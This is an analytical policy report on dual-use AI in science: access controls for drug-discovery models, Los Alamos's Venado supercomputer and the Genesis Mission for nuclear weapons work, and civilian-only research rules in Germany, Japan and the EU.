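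Controlled access limits who can use a model without changing the model's abilities. The 2022 commentary suggested that developers put sensitive models behind an API, which lets users send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could restrict how many molecules a user generates and steer the results away from toxicity. The commentary also proposed waiting lists, with applicants' credentials checked before they receive sensitive models, code or data.

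An API lets its owner see suspicious requests and cut off a user, which Google DeepMind cannot do once it has sent an approved applicant the AlphaFold 3 weights. But an API also hinders legitimate scientists, who may want to inspect a model, adapt it to their own data, or keep an unpublished drug idea off another company's computers. Scientists without a well-known employer may struggle to pass the vetting. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few models with clearly dangerous abilities, but not for every program that predicts toxicity, because drug companies need those programs to make medicines safer.

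Someone has to decide which models are dangerous, ideally before they are public. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses upstream reviews, which weigh a biological model's risks against its benefits at an early stage. American oversight of risky research does not reliably provide such a review. In 2021, the federal rules on dangerous life-science research applied to a short list of germs and toxins and did not cover designing chemicals on a computer, even though federal health grants had supported the company's software. A broader policy in 2024 encouraged but did not require laboratories to consider the risks of biological computer models. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

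American rules for private companies are also limited. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary. The United States has a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but it is tied to federally funded research and does not bind every private supplier. The Belfer report recommends universal screening with checks on customers, which would catch some dangerous DNA orders regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer had used, but would not cover chemicals.

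### Individuals and armed forces

Most of these safeguards are designed for individuals and small groups, who may lack expertise and usually have to buy what they need, so an identity check or a refused order could stop them. A state's armed forces can employ chemists, build a laboratory and train their own model, so controls on a company's software would at most slow them down. A hostile government could also pass an identity check by applying through one of its universities.

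For states, the main barriers are the treaties and the consequences of being caught, but these have not always been enough. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. President Bashar al-Assad's forces nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

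More recently, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of growing violations in Ukraine. It cited Dutch and German intelligence services, which had concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons, and Ukraine's reports of more than 10,000 breaches since 2022. According to the statement, three OPCW reports had confirmed violations along the front, but Britain was still urging the organisation to identify who was responsible. The OPCW's laboratories had found tear gas in samples from the area, and its use as a weapon in war is illegal.

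Neither government needed AI to find a chemical to use. This supports von Csefalvay's view that a shortage of new poisons does not hold states back. It also suggests that inspectors who can find hidden stocks and establish who used chemical weapons do more to restrain armed forces than any filter on a drug-discovery model. Koblentz reported in October 2026 that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as Syria's new government was helping the OPCW deal with the remains of Assad's chemical weapons program.

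## The Venado supercomputer and the Genesis Mission

The United States has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but none that stops it from designing nuclear ones. It designs them at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal, oversees all three. The department also funds a great deal of civilian science, some of it at the same laboratories.

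In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer that had spent its first year on open research, to a classified network. That November, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' computers, data and AI models in a single system called the Genesis Mission.

### Venado's first year

Venado began operating in April 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024), it has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor suited to AI, and 920 with ordinary processors only. The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, put its speed at about ten billion billion calculations a second. That figure is for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

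Some of the first year's research replaced slow calculations with trained networks. To predict how a material will behave, physicists need to know how its atoms push and pull on each other. They use a function called an interatomic potential, which gives the energy $E$ of any arrangement of atoms. The force on atom $i$ then follows from how the energy changes as that atom moves:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\nabla_i E$$

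Calculating energies with quantum mechanics is accurate but slow. Danny Perez, who led one of the teams, says in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) that for 20 years researchers had to choose between a brief, accurate simulation of a tiny system and a cruder simulation of a large one. His team trained neural networks to imitate the quantum results. Such networks can make large errors on arrangements of atoms unlike their training examples, so the team automated the search for gaps in the examples. With Venado, the team ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and could produce a new network within 24 hours. Without it, the calculations would have taken weeks. The networks could help researchers choose materials for the walls of fusion reactors.

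Another team trained a network with three billion weights to predict how and when materials break, including steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and PBX, a plastic-bonded explosive. A later part of the same Los Alamos National Laboratory series lists bridges and earthquake-proof buildings among the uses, along with weapons design, where engineers need to know how metals and high explosives break apart. Venado's open research was therefore already partly dual-use. Other projects dealt with DNA and treating disease, and with making power grids more resilient.

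### Whether Los Alamos always planned the move

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory added that "the plan was always to move the machine" to a secure network. Earlier statements support part of this claim.

When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) first described Venado, it listed research on materials, power grids and wildfires, and did not mention a classified network. At the launch in 2024, officials said Venado would serve both national security and basic science. The best evidence that the laboratory planned to use it for classified work dates from July 2024, six months before the laboratory announced that OpenAI's models would run on Venado. Jim Lujan, who managed the laboratory's supercomputing programme, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts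 a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) that one goal of the purchase was to move "a portion of the system" to classified work at some point in its life. His colleague Galen Shipman called Venado a joint investment by the weapons and science sides of the laboratory.

The earlier plan covered only a portion of Venado, and Los Alamos had no timeline for it. The laboratory was expecting a separate computer for classified AI work and did not plan to run OpenAI's software on Venado. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network and run OpenAI's models. Mark Chadwick, an associate director, later said the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI".

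The move is therefore best described as a planned sequence that went further and faster than the original plan. A weapons laboratory already owned Venado and had bought it partly for weapons work, so this was not the conversion of a purely civilian computer, and no outside institution had to agree to it. Venado only had to change networks, whereas ILLIAC IV went from a university to a NASA centre before the Pentagon took over most of its time.

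The OpenAI model is a clearer case of repurposing, because OpenAI developed it as a commercial product. Vox reports that in May 2025 company representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that "for the very first time" on a large scale, the laboratory was not in a leadership role. In the past, the government had often funded a technology before companies found uses for it.

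OpenAI had relaxed its policy on military uses the year before the agreement. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from researchers with security clearances. It described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. NNSA has since described considerably broader aims for AI than these.

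### What the move changed

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia now share Venado, and users need a security clearance. Perez's team had been working with a materials research centre in Germany, but outside partners like that cannot normally log in to a classified American computer.

The publishing rules also differ for classified work. Unclassified research at the laboratories usually appears in scientific journals, according to Nextgov/FCW. Scientists can sometimes publish a harmless result from a classified computer, but a reviewer has to clear it first, and outside researchers can't rerun the calculation on the same data. The work the teams published during Venado's open year stays public.

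Los Alamos named plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats as subjects for the classified machine. Another subject is how whole weapons behave. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so it relies on simulations to check whether old or damaged warheads would still work. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputers, told Keating that his colleagues can take a weapon, "give it the disease that we want and then blow it up" in a thousand different ways. Grider was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the OpenAI model.

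The harm to open science is harder to measure. Vox reports that the move cut off ongoing research projects but does not say how many. Los Alamos still had Chicoma, an older supercomputer for open science, and in August 2025 it expected to install a new AI machine for basic research in 2026. In October, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two new computers, Mission for classified work only and Vision for unclassified work, and expected both to be running in 2027. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for their full deployment. Researchers who lost access to Venado may therefore wait two years or more for a comparable machine. The October announcement includes no commitment to keep Vision unclassified, and Venado was itself moved from open science to classified work.

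### The order, the platform and the 26 challenges

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives its full text, which compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It directs the Secretary of Energy to create the American Science and Security Platform, which is to provide:

- the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
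- AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that can explore designs and evaluate experiments;
- access to scientific data, including open, government and company datasets;
- tools for automated experiments and manufacturing.

The order gave the secretary 120 days to identify the first data and models. It also set a target of showing within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, that the platform worked on at least one problem.

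Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the work, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The department has 17 national laboratories. Its launch announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), listed energy, scientific discovery and national security as the three aims. The national security aim included the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile, so the Genesis Mission has had a weapons purpose since its launch.

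In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the platform, described in Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Most are civilian, covering areas such as fusion power, the electricity grid and automated laboratories. Two of the others directly concern making nuclear weapons, according to a summary by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that broadly supports the project. One would build a digital copy of the weapons complex so that designers and factories can develop new weapons faster. The other would speed up the development and certification of materials for the arsenal. Several more involve detecting nuclear smuggling or tracing the source of nuclear material, which are security tasks but do not produce weapons.

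By July 2026 the project had spread well beyond the Department of Energy. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that more than 15 agencies would contribute money, data or facilities. The revised set of challenges included childhood cancer, chronic disease and "conventional and nuclear weapon components". NNSA is to work with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to shorten the design, testing and certification of these components. The Department of War is also taking part in challenges on drug discovery, industrial biology and quantum computing.

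Weapons laboratories also do civilian work under the programme. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

### NNSA's own AI programme

NNSA moved faster than the rest of the department. A week after the order, it issued a request for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security" (NNSA, 2025), which let it survey the market without committing anybody to a contract. It asked AI companies, cloud providers, universities and think tanks how to run AI on classified systems, prepare training data, improve models and organise partnerships. Its aims included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines", strengthening efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and developing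 "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". Replies were due by 23 January 2026.

In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). The agency's first Genesis work will run on it. The system connects NNSA's laboratories and factories and lets designers and manufacturers use the same software in a shared secure environment, which they previously lacked.

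### How a shared platform makes transfer cheaper

Suppose a civilian laboratory has trained a network to predict cracks in bridge steel, and a weapons team wants to use it for a bomb's metal case. The team needs data, a model, a computer and someone who understands all three. A shared platform makes each of these easier to get.

To reuse civilian data, the weapons team would normally have to find the measurements, work out their units and how they were made, and convert them to its own format. The Genesis Mission order requires the Department of Energy to standardise its first datasets and record where they came from. The department's slides describe a single team that prepares both its data and NNSA's, so much of the conversion may be complete before anyone considers a military use.

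The team would then fine-tune the civilian network instead of training its own. This does not always work. Most of the networks that Los Alamos scientists fine-tuned on their explosive-driven simulation did badly. Common formats would remove some of the difficulty, but slow cracks in a bridge would still differ from metal under an explosive shock. A broad model like Venado's fracture network, which already covers both steel and an explosive, probably has less to learn.

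Vision and Mission will have the same type of chips and the same basic design, so software written for open science on Vision should need few changes to work on weapons problems on Mission. Staff can carry a trained network to the classified side on a drive, as OpenAI's staff did.

Finally, repurposing a scientific network requires people who are willing and cleared to do the work. A university scientist who built the network might refuse to help with a bomb or have to wait months for a clearance. A Los Alamos scientist may already hold one and can move between scientific and weapons work without changing employer. OpenAI's cleared researchers can play a similar role for commercial models.

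A large weapons project could always have spent months on preparation. The time saved matters most for small projects, which might not have justified that much preparation but may be worth trying if they take a few days. Civilian scientists benefit in the same way when they borrow unclassified tools from a weapons laboratory.

### The walls between civilian and weapons work

Classification is the strongest remaining barrier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear materials, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. People need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. Someone who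 reveals it to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for life.

A network's weights can reveal parts of its training data, so the law also requires a team that fine-tunes a civilian model on warhead data to protect the new weights. The civilian scientists who made the original are unlikely to get the improved version back.

But classification, which keeps warhead data away from universities, does nothing to stop warhead designers from using the data universities publish.

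Most of the order's own safeguards have the same limitation. The order requires the department to vet users, control access to data, and follow the rules on classification, privacy, intellectual property and export controls. These duties protect government secrets, companies and patients, but none of them reserves a dataset or model for civilian use. Privacy law may be a partial exception, since it could prevent a weapons laboratory from using medical records that patients provided for research. According to Nuclear News, the department's plans for some nuclear facilities also include audit logs, which could show who used a system but would not restrict how it is used.

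Separate budgets are a more useful barrier against military use. The Institute for Progress reports that in a 2025 spending law, Congress gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and NNSA $115 million. Agencies can generally spend money only for the purposes Congress specified, so NNSA cannot simply use the civilian fund to pay weapons designers. But it can copy a model that the civilian fund has already paid for, because copying requires no transfer of money. Joint purchases such as Venado further weaken the separation.

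Congress can also withhold new money. In his 2027 budget, Trump requested $1.2 billion for an office of AI and quantum technology that would support the Genesis Mission. As of early July 2026, the responsible House subcommittee had left the money out of its bill, and the Senate was still deliberating.

The order provides for little outside scrutiny. Each year the secretary must report to the president on matters such as the platform's abilities, its users and its scientific results. The order does not require the secretary to publish this report or to separate civilian work from weapons work. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a scientist who objected to a military use of shared data could not sue under it.

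### Aires Tide

The main public result so far is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. In June, NNSA (2026) called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". The three weapons laboratories designed it using Venado and Livermore's El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and worked with NNSA's Kansas City plant to make it with 3D printing. In May, crews dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army testing ground in Utah, and NNSA judged both flights successful.

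Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, gave more detail that September in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). He wrote that the designers used a leading commercial AI model, which he did not name, under a government licence and with safeguards adjusted for national security work. The model ran on classified computers with no outside connection, so only the government could see its answers.

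NNSA says that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Its announcement gives neither the cost in dollars nor the project used for comparison. It also does not separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which alone can save a lot of time on a one-off object. A test vehicle is also much easier to get right than a nuclear warhead, which has to survive decades of storage and then work the first time.

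Aires Tide shows that a commercial model and a computer from Venado's open year have contributed to hardware for the weapons programme. There is no public evidence that AI has designed a warhead, and Aires Tide does not show that it can. Other uses are still only hoped for. Mike Lang, who directs Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, suggested to Keating that AI might help find an explosive that is safer to drop or less toxic to handle, or parts that are cheaper to make.

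### The case for one system and the case against

The simplest defence of the Genesis Mission is that weapons scientists and civilian scientists need many of the same things. Separate computers, data teams and models for each would cost more and probably leave both groups with worse tools. The government's scientific infrastructure has also had unexpected benefits. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, started the collection of protein structures later used to train AlphaFold.

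Williams also argues that faster warhead development would strengthen deterrence. New warheads take years to develop, so the United States may be slow to respond if Russia or China fields an unexpected weapon. Rivals would have less reason to try this if the United States could quickly produce new nuclear weapons tailored to the threat. He also distinguishes firmly between designing weapons, where he thinks AI can help, and deciding to use them, which only the president may do. This distinction is a fair answer to people who worry about experiments in which AI models chose nuclear strikes in war games.

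The deterrence argument is less convincing. Williams says that the United States is in a "capabilities race", not an arms race, but a rival that sees American weapons development speeding up may well try to speed up its own. Russia and China can buy or build AI too. Nobody can yet know whether faster development would do more to deter rivals or to make them speed up, because the ability to produce new warheads quickly does not exist.

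Critics are more concerned about oversight. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of groups that monitor the weapons complex, calls the programme "the Next Oversight Gap" in the title of its article about Livermore, *Project Genesis at LLNL*. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise the oversight of dual-use research, particularly as AI and automated laboratories speed up that research. The Institute for Progress thinks 26 challenges are too many, and wants the department to choose fewer, set measurable goals and report its progress to Congress.

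The programme has some outside oversight, because Congress controls its money and can ask for classified briefings. There is better evidence for the critics' other concern, that civilian science will come to depend on weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado when its national security priorities changed, and nothing in the public record shows that the researchers who lost access had a say. Scientists who build their work around the Genesis platform could face the same problem on a larger scale. The department could reduce that risk, without revealing how to build a warhead, by guaranteeing open research a fixed share of computing time and publishing each year how much time went to civilian and to weapons work.

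## Civilian-only research rules in Germany, Japan and the European Union

The researchers who lost access to Venado had no rule to appeal to. Some universities and funders have tried to provide such a rule in advance by committing to do or fund only research with civilian aims. These commitments keep military purposes out of civilian research, whereas the American Mansfield Amendment kept research without a military purpose off the defence budget. Germany, Japan and the European Union all have civilian-only rules but are loosening them.

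### What a German civil clause says

German universities call a civilian-only research rule a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) describes it as the first in the country. The clause was voluntary, and arguments about working with arms companies kept recurring, so in 2015 the state of Bremen wrote it into its higher education law, which limits research, teaching and study to peaceful purposes.

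*Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Scientists for Future, reports that Germany has about 70 civil clauses and about 400 universities. That suggests roughly one university in six has a clause, but the estimate is imprecise because the 70 include clauses at research institutes, and a single clause in state law can cover several universities. In 2022, only Bremen and Thuringia had clauses in their higher education laws, according to the heads of the engineering academy acatech, quoted in *Militarisierung der Forschung*, a paper by the trade union ver.di.

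The Technical University of Berlin has one of the better-documented civilian-only clauses. In May 1991, its academic senate decided that the university should do no armaments research and should turn down contracts and grants for it. *Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026), a written answer from the city's government to a member of its parliament, explains how the clause works in practice.

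Researchers applying for outside funding must state in an electronic project file whether their project is mainly civilian or mainly military. If something suggests a military aim, the university investigates and its president makes the final decision. The test is whether the project primarily serves military purposes, such as developing weapons or equipping armed forces. The university accepts that others may later put basic research to military uses that neither the scientists nor the funder intended.

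The university examines two or three cases a year. In almost all of them, the researchers have cleared up the doubts or the university and the funder have agreed on a civilian aim in the contract. The president's office has approved the large majority of the cases that reached it, and no researcher has gone to court. These figures suggest that the clause rarely stops a project once someone proposes it. It may still deter scientists from proposing some projects, but nobody counts those.

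The university doesn't apply the clause to research funded entirely from a department's regular budget, or to work that staff do as a side job. Fine-tuning a published AI model can be cheap enough to need no outside funding, so the clause may not cover it.

### The argument about academic freedom

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of research and teaching, and both supporters and opponents of civil clauses rely on this. Opponents argue that the freedom belongs to the individual scientist, so a university that forbids military research is restricting its own professors. In a Bavarian parliament debate in July 2024, a speaker called the clauses unconstitutional and cited a 2014 resolution by the German association of university professors (Bayerischer Landtag, *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum*, 2024).

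Supporters reply that universities also have academic freedom, which includes choosing partners and setting ethical standards. Brosius and colleagues add that the Basic Law forbids acts intended to disturb the peaceful coexistence of nations. This prohibition is a weak argument against research for national defence, which the Basic Law provides for, but it shows that the drafters cared about what people used their freedoms for.

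A Bavarian law to support the German armed forces, in effect since 1 August 2024, prohibits universities from restricting research to civilian uses. It also states that Germany and its NATO allies may use research results for military purposes. Another provision stated that universities "should" cooperate with the armed forces, and required them to do so if the state's science ministry found it necessary for national security.

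A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law in Bavaria's Constitutional Court. The court's judgment of 3 March 2026, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), struck down compulsory cooperation because only the federal government may legislate on defence, but left the general instruction to cooperate in place.

The ban on civil clauses also stood, though the court dismissed that part of the case as inadmissible without fully reviewing the ban. It reasoned that the ban does not force anyone to do military research and stops universities from blocking researchers who want to work with the army. The court did not think a university could invoke academic freedom against its own researchers. It left open whether the ban violates universities' right to govern themselves, because only a university could bring that complaint and no university was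 among the plaintiffs.

The court also read the sentence on military use narrowly. On that reading, the sentence means only that a civil clause cannot stop the owner of an invention from offering it for military use. It does not let the army take other people's results without their permission.

The ruling therefore doesn't make civil clauses illegal in the rest of Germany. Berlin's government said in April 2026 that it had no plans to ban them, and that whether a clause is constitutional depends on its wording.

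### Kassel and Bremen in late 2026

Elsewhere, universities and politicians have begun removing the civilian-only clauses. The University of Kassel's clause committed it to exclusively peaceful aims and civilian purposes. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff campaign, reports that 82% of voters in a student ballot wanted to keep the clause and that hundreds of staff, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition. The campaign also wanted an elected ethics committee with binding powers, according to Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*.

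*Zivilklausel*, an episode of Universität Kassel's podcast, confirms that the university's senate changed the clause anyway in early November. Hog (2026), in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, described the draft before the vote. It no longer expressly excluded military research and instead encouraged scholars to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military benefits.

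People gave this difficulty as one reason for the change. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the senate, answered that civilian goods have always had military uses, and that the purpose of the research is what counts, which people can easily identify. He is right about most contracts, since a university can usually tell whether a customer wants a drone to inspect crops or to find tanks. But it is much harder to say what a broad scientific model is for, and its developers may not know yet.

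On 3 December 2026 two opposition parties in Bremen, the CDU and the FDP, announced that they would challenge the oldest of the modern clauses in court. The state's science senator, Henrike Müller of the Greens, introduced the motion that put the clause into law, but Böhm reports that she now wants to abolish it too.

### Japan's Science Council and the defence ministry's fund

Japan's best-known rule is only a recommendation from the Science Council of Japan. The council was founded in 1949, and in 2017 its 210 members represented about 840,000 of the country's researchers. In 1950, out of remorse for scientists' part in the Second World War, it declared that they would never engage in research for war. It repeated this in 1967 for research with "military purposes", after news that the American military had helped pay for a conference of the Physical Society of Japan (The Japan Times, 2017).

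In 2015, Japan's defence ministry opened a research fund to civilian institutions. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the fund's budget grew from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in the second and ¥11 billion in the third.

The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*. The Council affirmed the two earlier statements and objected that the fund chose projects for their likely value to future defence equipment, and that ministry officials, not outside experts, supervised the work. It asked each university to set up a review of the aims, methods and potential applications of proposals that might serve military research, but it did not tell scientists to refuse the money. This test is wider than the one in Berlin, which excludes unintended later uses.

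The ministry's terms answer some of these objections. According to Nishiyama's *Academic Research for Defense* (2021), researchers may publish their results without restriction, the ministry neither gives them secrets nor classifies their findings, and its programme officers do not interfere in the content. The Council's complaint about selection remains, since a fund can steer science by choosing what to pay for.

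Universities submitted 58 applications to the fund in 2015, 23 in 2016, 22 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. Most of this decline came before the Council's 2017 statement. The ministry had accepted only nine of 109 proposals from all applicants in the first year, which probably discouraged some people, and the Council's public debate in 2016 may have discouraged others. The statement may well have helped to keep the numbers low afterwards, but university applications rose to 44 in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

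In 2026 the ministry chose 47 projects, including one on communications technology at Nagoya University. The university has had a Peace Charter since 1987, but the charter did not keep it out of the fund. *视频丨日本民间团体集会 反对大学研究用于军事目的* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, covers a protest there. China has its own reasons to publicise opposition to Japanese rearmament.

### The reform of the Council

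The Council had itself become less categorical by July 2022, when its president, Takaaki Kajita, told the government that it was no longer realistic to divide research simply into dual-use and other kinds. By then its relations with the government were poor. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga had refused to appoint six of the 105 people it had nominated as members.

In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a special public corporation, The Japan Times reported. Six former presidents protested, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), which is close to the Japanese Communist Party. They worried about the Council's independence because under the law the prime minister appoints auditors and evaluators. The change took effect on 1 October 2026. The party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, reported that the new president, Kazuto Kato, had promised to protect the Council's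 independence (*学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」*, 2026).

The conversion itself does not stop the Council from criticising military research. The government's spending plans probably matter more. In March 2026 Japan adopted a five-year science plan that promotes dual-use research for the first time, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). The Asahi Shimbun describes a plan for defence research bases at universities, in separate buildings with tighter security at the entrance. If researchers in those buildings handle defence secrets, the 2015 fund's promise of open publication would be hard to extend to them.

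### Horizon Europe and its successor

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of more than €90 billion and pays for a good deal of European climate science and AI. Article 7 of its founding regulation requires that the research have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Defence Fund pays for military research from a separate budget.

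Applicants declare that their project meets this requirement, and officials can reject one that doesn't. As in Berlin, the test is the project's aim. The European Commission's guidance allows work on technology that armies could also use, provided the project's objectives are civilian. A team may develop a better ocean model for fisheries but not one for hiding submarines, even if the two models would share nearly all their code. The requirement does not cover what other people do with the published results.

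In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper with three options for supporting dual-use research. The EU could improve the existing arrangement, for example by helping companies move from civilian to defence funding. It could drop the exclusive civilian focus in selected parts of the next programme. Or it could create a separate fund for dual-use research. University associations mostly preferred to keep the civilian focus and improve the links between civilian and defence funding.

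In July 2025 the Commission instead proposed a successor to Horizon Europe, worth €175 billion over seven years, that would drop the general requirement of an exclusive civilian focus. The new programme could fund dual-use projects, while a new European Competitiveness Fund would pay for most purely military research. In April 2025 the Commission had already proposed letting the European Innovation Council, which invests in start-ups under the current programme, back defence companies. The European Parliament and member governments agreed on a version of the April package in November.

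The successor is due to start in January 2028. As of December 2026, an ordinary research grant still requires an exclusively civilian aim, though some investments in companies are exempt. Whether the aim is civilian will probably matter much less for projects planned for 2028.

### Shared supercomputers and AI factories

The EU also controls access to the supercomputers it buys jointly with member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, including LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation opens the machines to public and private users and directs their use towards civilian applications, though its wording is somewhat less absolute than Horizon Europe's. In 2024 the EU added AI factories to the same framework. These centres combine a computer suited to AI with data and technical help for start-ups and scientists.

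The Commission also wants to allow more defence work here. Its April 2025 package would extend the Digital Europe Programme, which helps pay for these machines, to dual-use applications. In January 2026 member states also cleared the way for AI gigafactories, much larger centres that rely partly on private investors, so rules attached to public computing time will probably cover a smaller share of their work.

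Joint ownership may protect civilian users better than the wording of the rules does. Los Alamos could move Venado to a classified network on its own authority, but a German ministry would need the EU's consent to do the same with JUPITER. Military users could still get computing time without converting the whole machine. Member states allocate part of the time themselves, and application reviewers, like the Americans who guarded India's Cray, have trouble telling what a fluid simulation is for.

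### The case for and against the rules

The Bavarian government told the court that, after Russia's attack on Ukraine, Germany needs armed forces that can defend the country and its allies, and that these forces depend on knowledge and trained people from universities. Rules that keep scientists and soldiers apart also make governments pay twice for similar work, and they restrict a country's own military but not foreign ones. A German civil clause can stop a German navy contract, while the Chinese officers' university that built XiHe trained it on a French ocean archive without asking permission. *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*, from the Japanese security think tank JFSS, similarly accuses the Science Council of a double standard.

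The academic case for civilian-only rules is mostly about the effect of military money on universities. Brosius and colleagues expect it to bring secrecy, publication bans, fewer foreign partnerships and self-censorship. They note that German universities get about €11 billion a year, some 28% of their funding, from outside grants and contracts, and that scientists funded this way usually have temporary jobs. Someone whose contract ends next year is not very free to turn down a defence project. They would keep most military research out of public universities, but scholars there could still study and debate it openly.

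Security is a convincing reason not to ban all cooperation with the military, particularly on defensive work that the scientists can publish. It is a much weaker reason for allowing secret laboratories on campus, since Germany and Japan can put those in defence institutes. The Bavarian court's reasoning also has a gap, because it treats a scientist's freedom to refuse military work as secure. That is true in law for a tenured professor, but the freedom means less to a researcher on a one-year contract.

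### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2 of the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Member states insisted on this exemption because they regard national security as their own responsibility. A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

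Both exemptions depend on the current use, so a model can move between them:

- If an army takes over a research model and uses it only for military purposes, the research exemption ends and the military one begins. The Act never applies to that use, and the army need not notify anyone.
- If a civilian agency borrows a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the agency must make sure that the system complies.
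- If a developer sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to it.

The Act therefore covers systems that move from military to civilian use, but not those that move the other way. Even when it applies, most scientific models face few requirements, because the strict duties are for high-risk uses. A model that helps run an electricity grid could qualify as high-risk, but one that produces a rainfall map would not.

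### A climate model that a defence ministry downloads

Suppose scientists at the Technical University of Berlin win a Horizon Europe grant to train a network that predicts regional drought and ocean temperatures decades ahead. They declare a civilian aim to the EU and record the project as civilian in the university's file. Both statements are true, so the project satisfies both rules. EuroHPC gives them computing time on the same grounds. A Japanese partner university that followed the Science Council's advice would also ask about potential applications and might notice that ocean temperatures matter to navies, but it would still be unlikely to reject a climate project with no military funding.

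The team publishes the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. The Copernicus licences for the training data allow this, and the EU's open science policy encourages it. A defence ministry then downloads the weights to predict where its bases will flood and where submarines will be hard to hear. Nobody reviews the ministry's purpose, because it has not asked for a grant, a contract or computing time. It is not bound by the university's civil clause or the team's grant agreement, since it signed neither, and the AI Act exempts its use.

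The rules would matter again if the ministry wanted help fine-tuning the model for submarine detection. That contract would be primarily military, so the Technical University of Berlin should refuse it, and the team could not spend its Horizon grant on the work. A Bavarian university could not refuse on the basis of a civil clause, though an individual scientist could. In Kassel the decision would now be left largely to the researchers' consciences. The ministry could instead hire a contractor or one of the team's former doctoral students, which might delay it by a few months.

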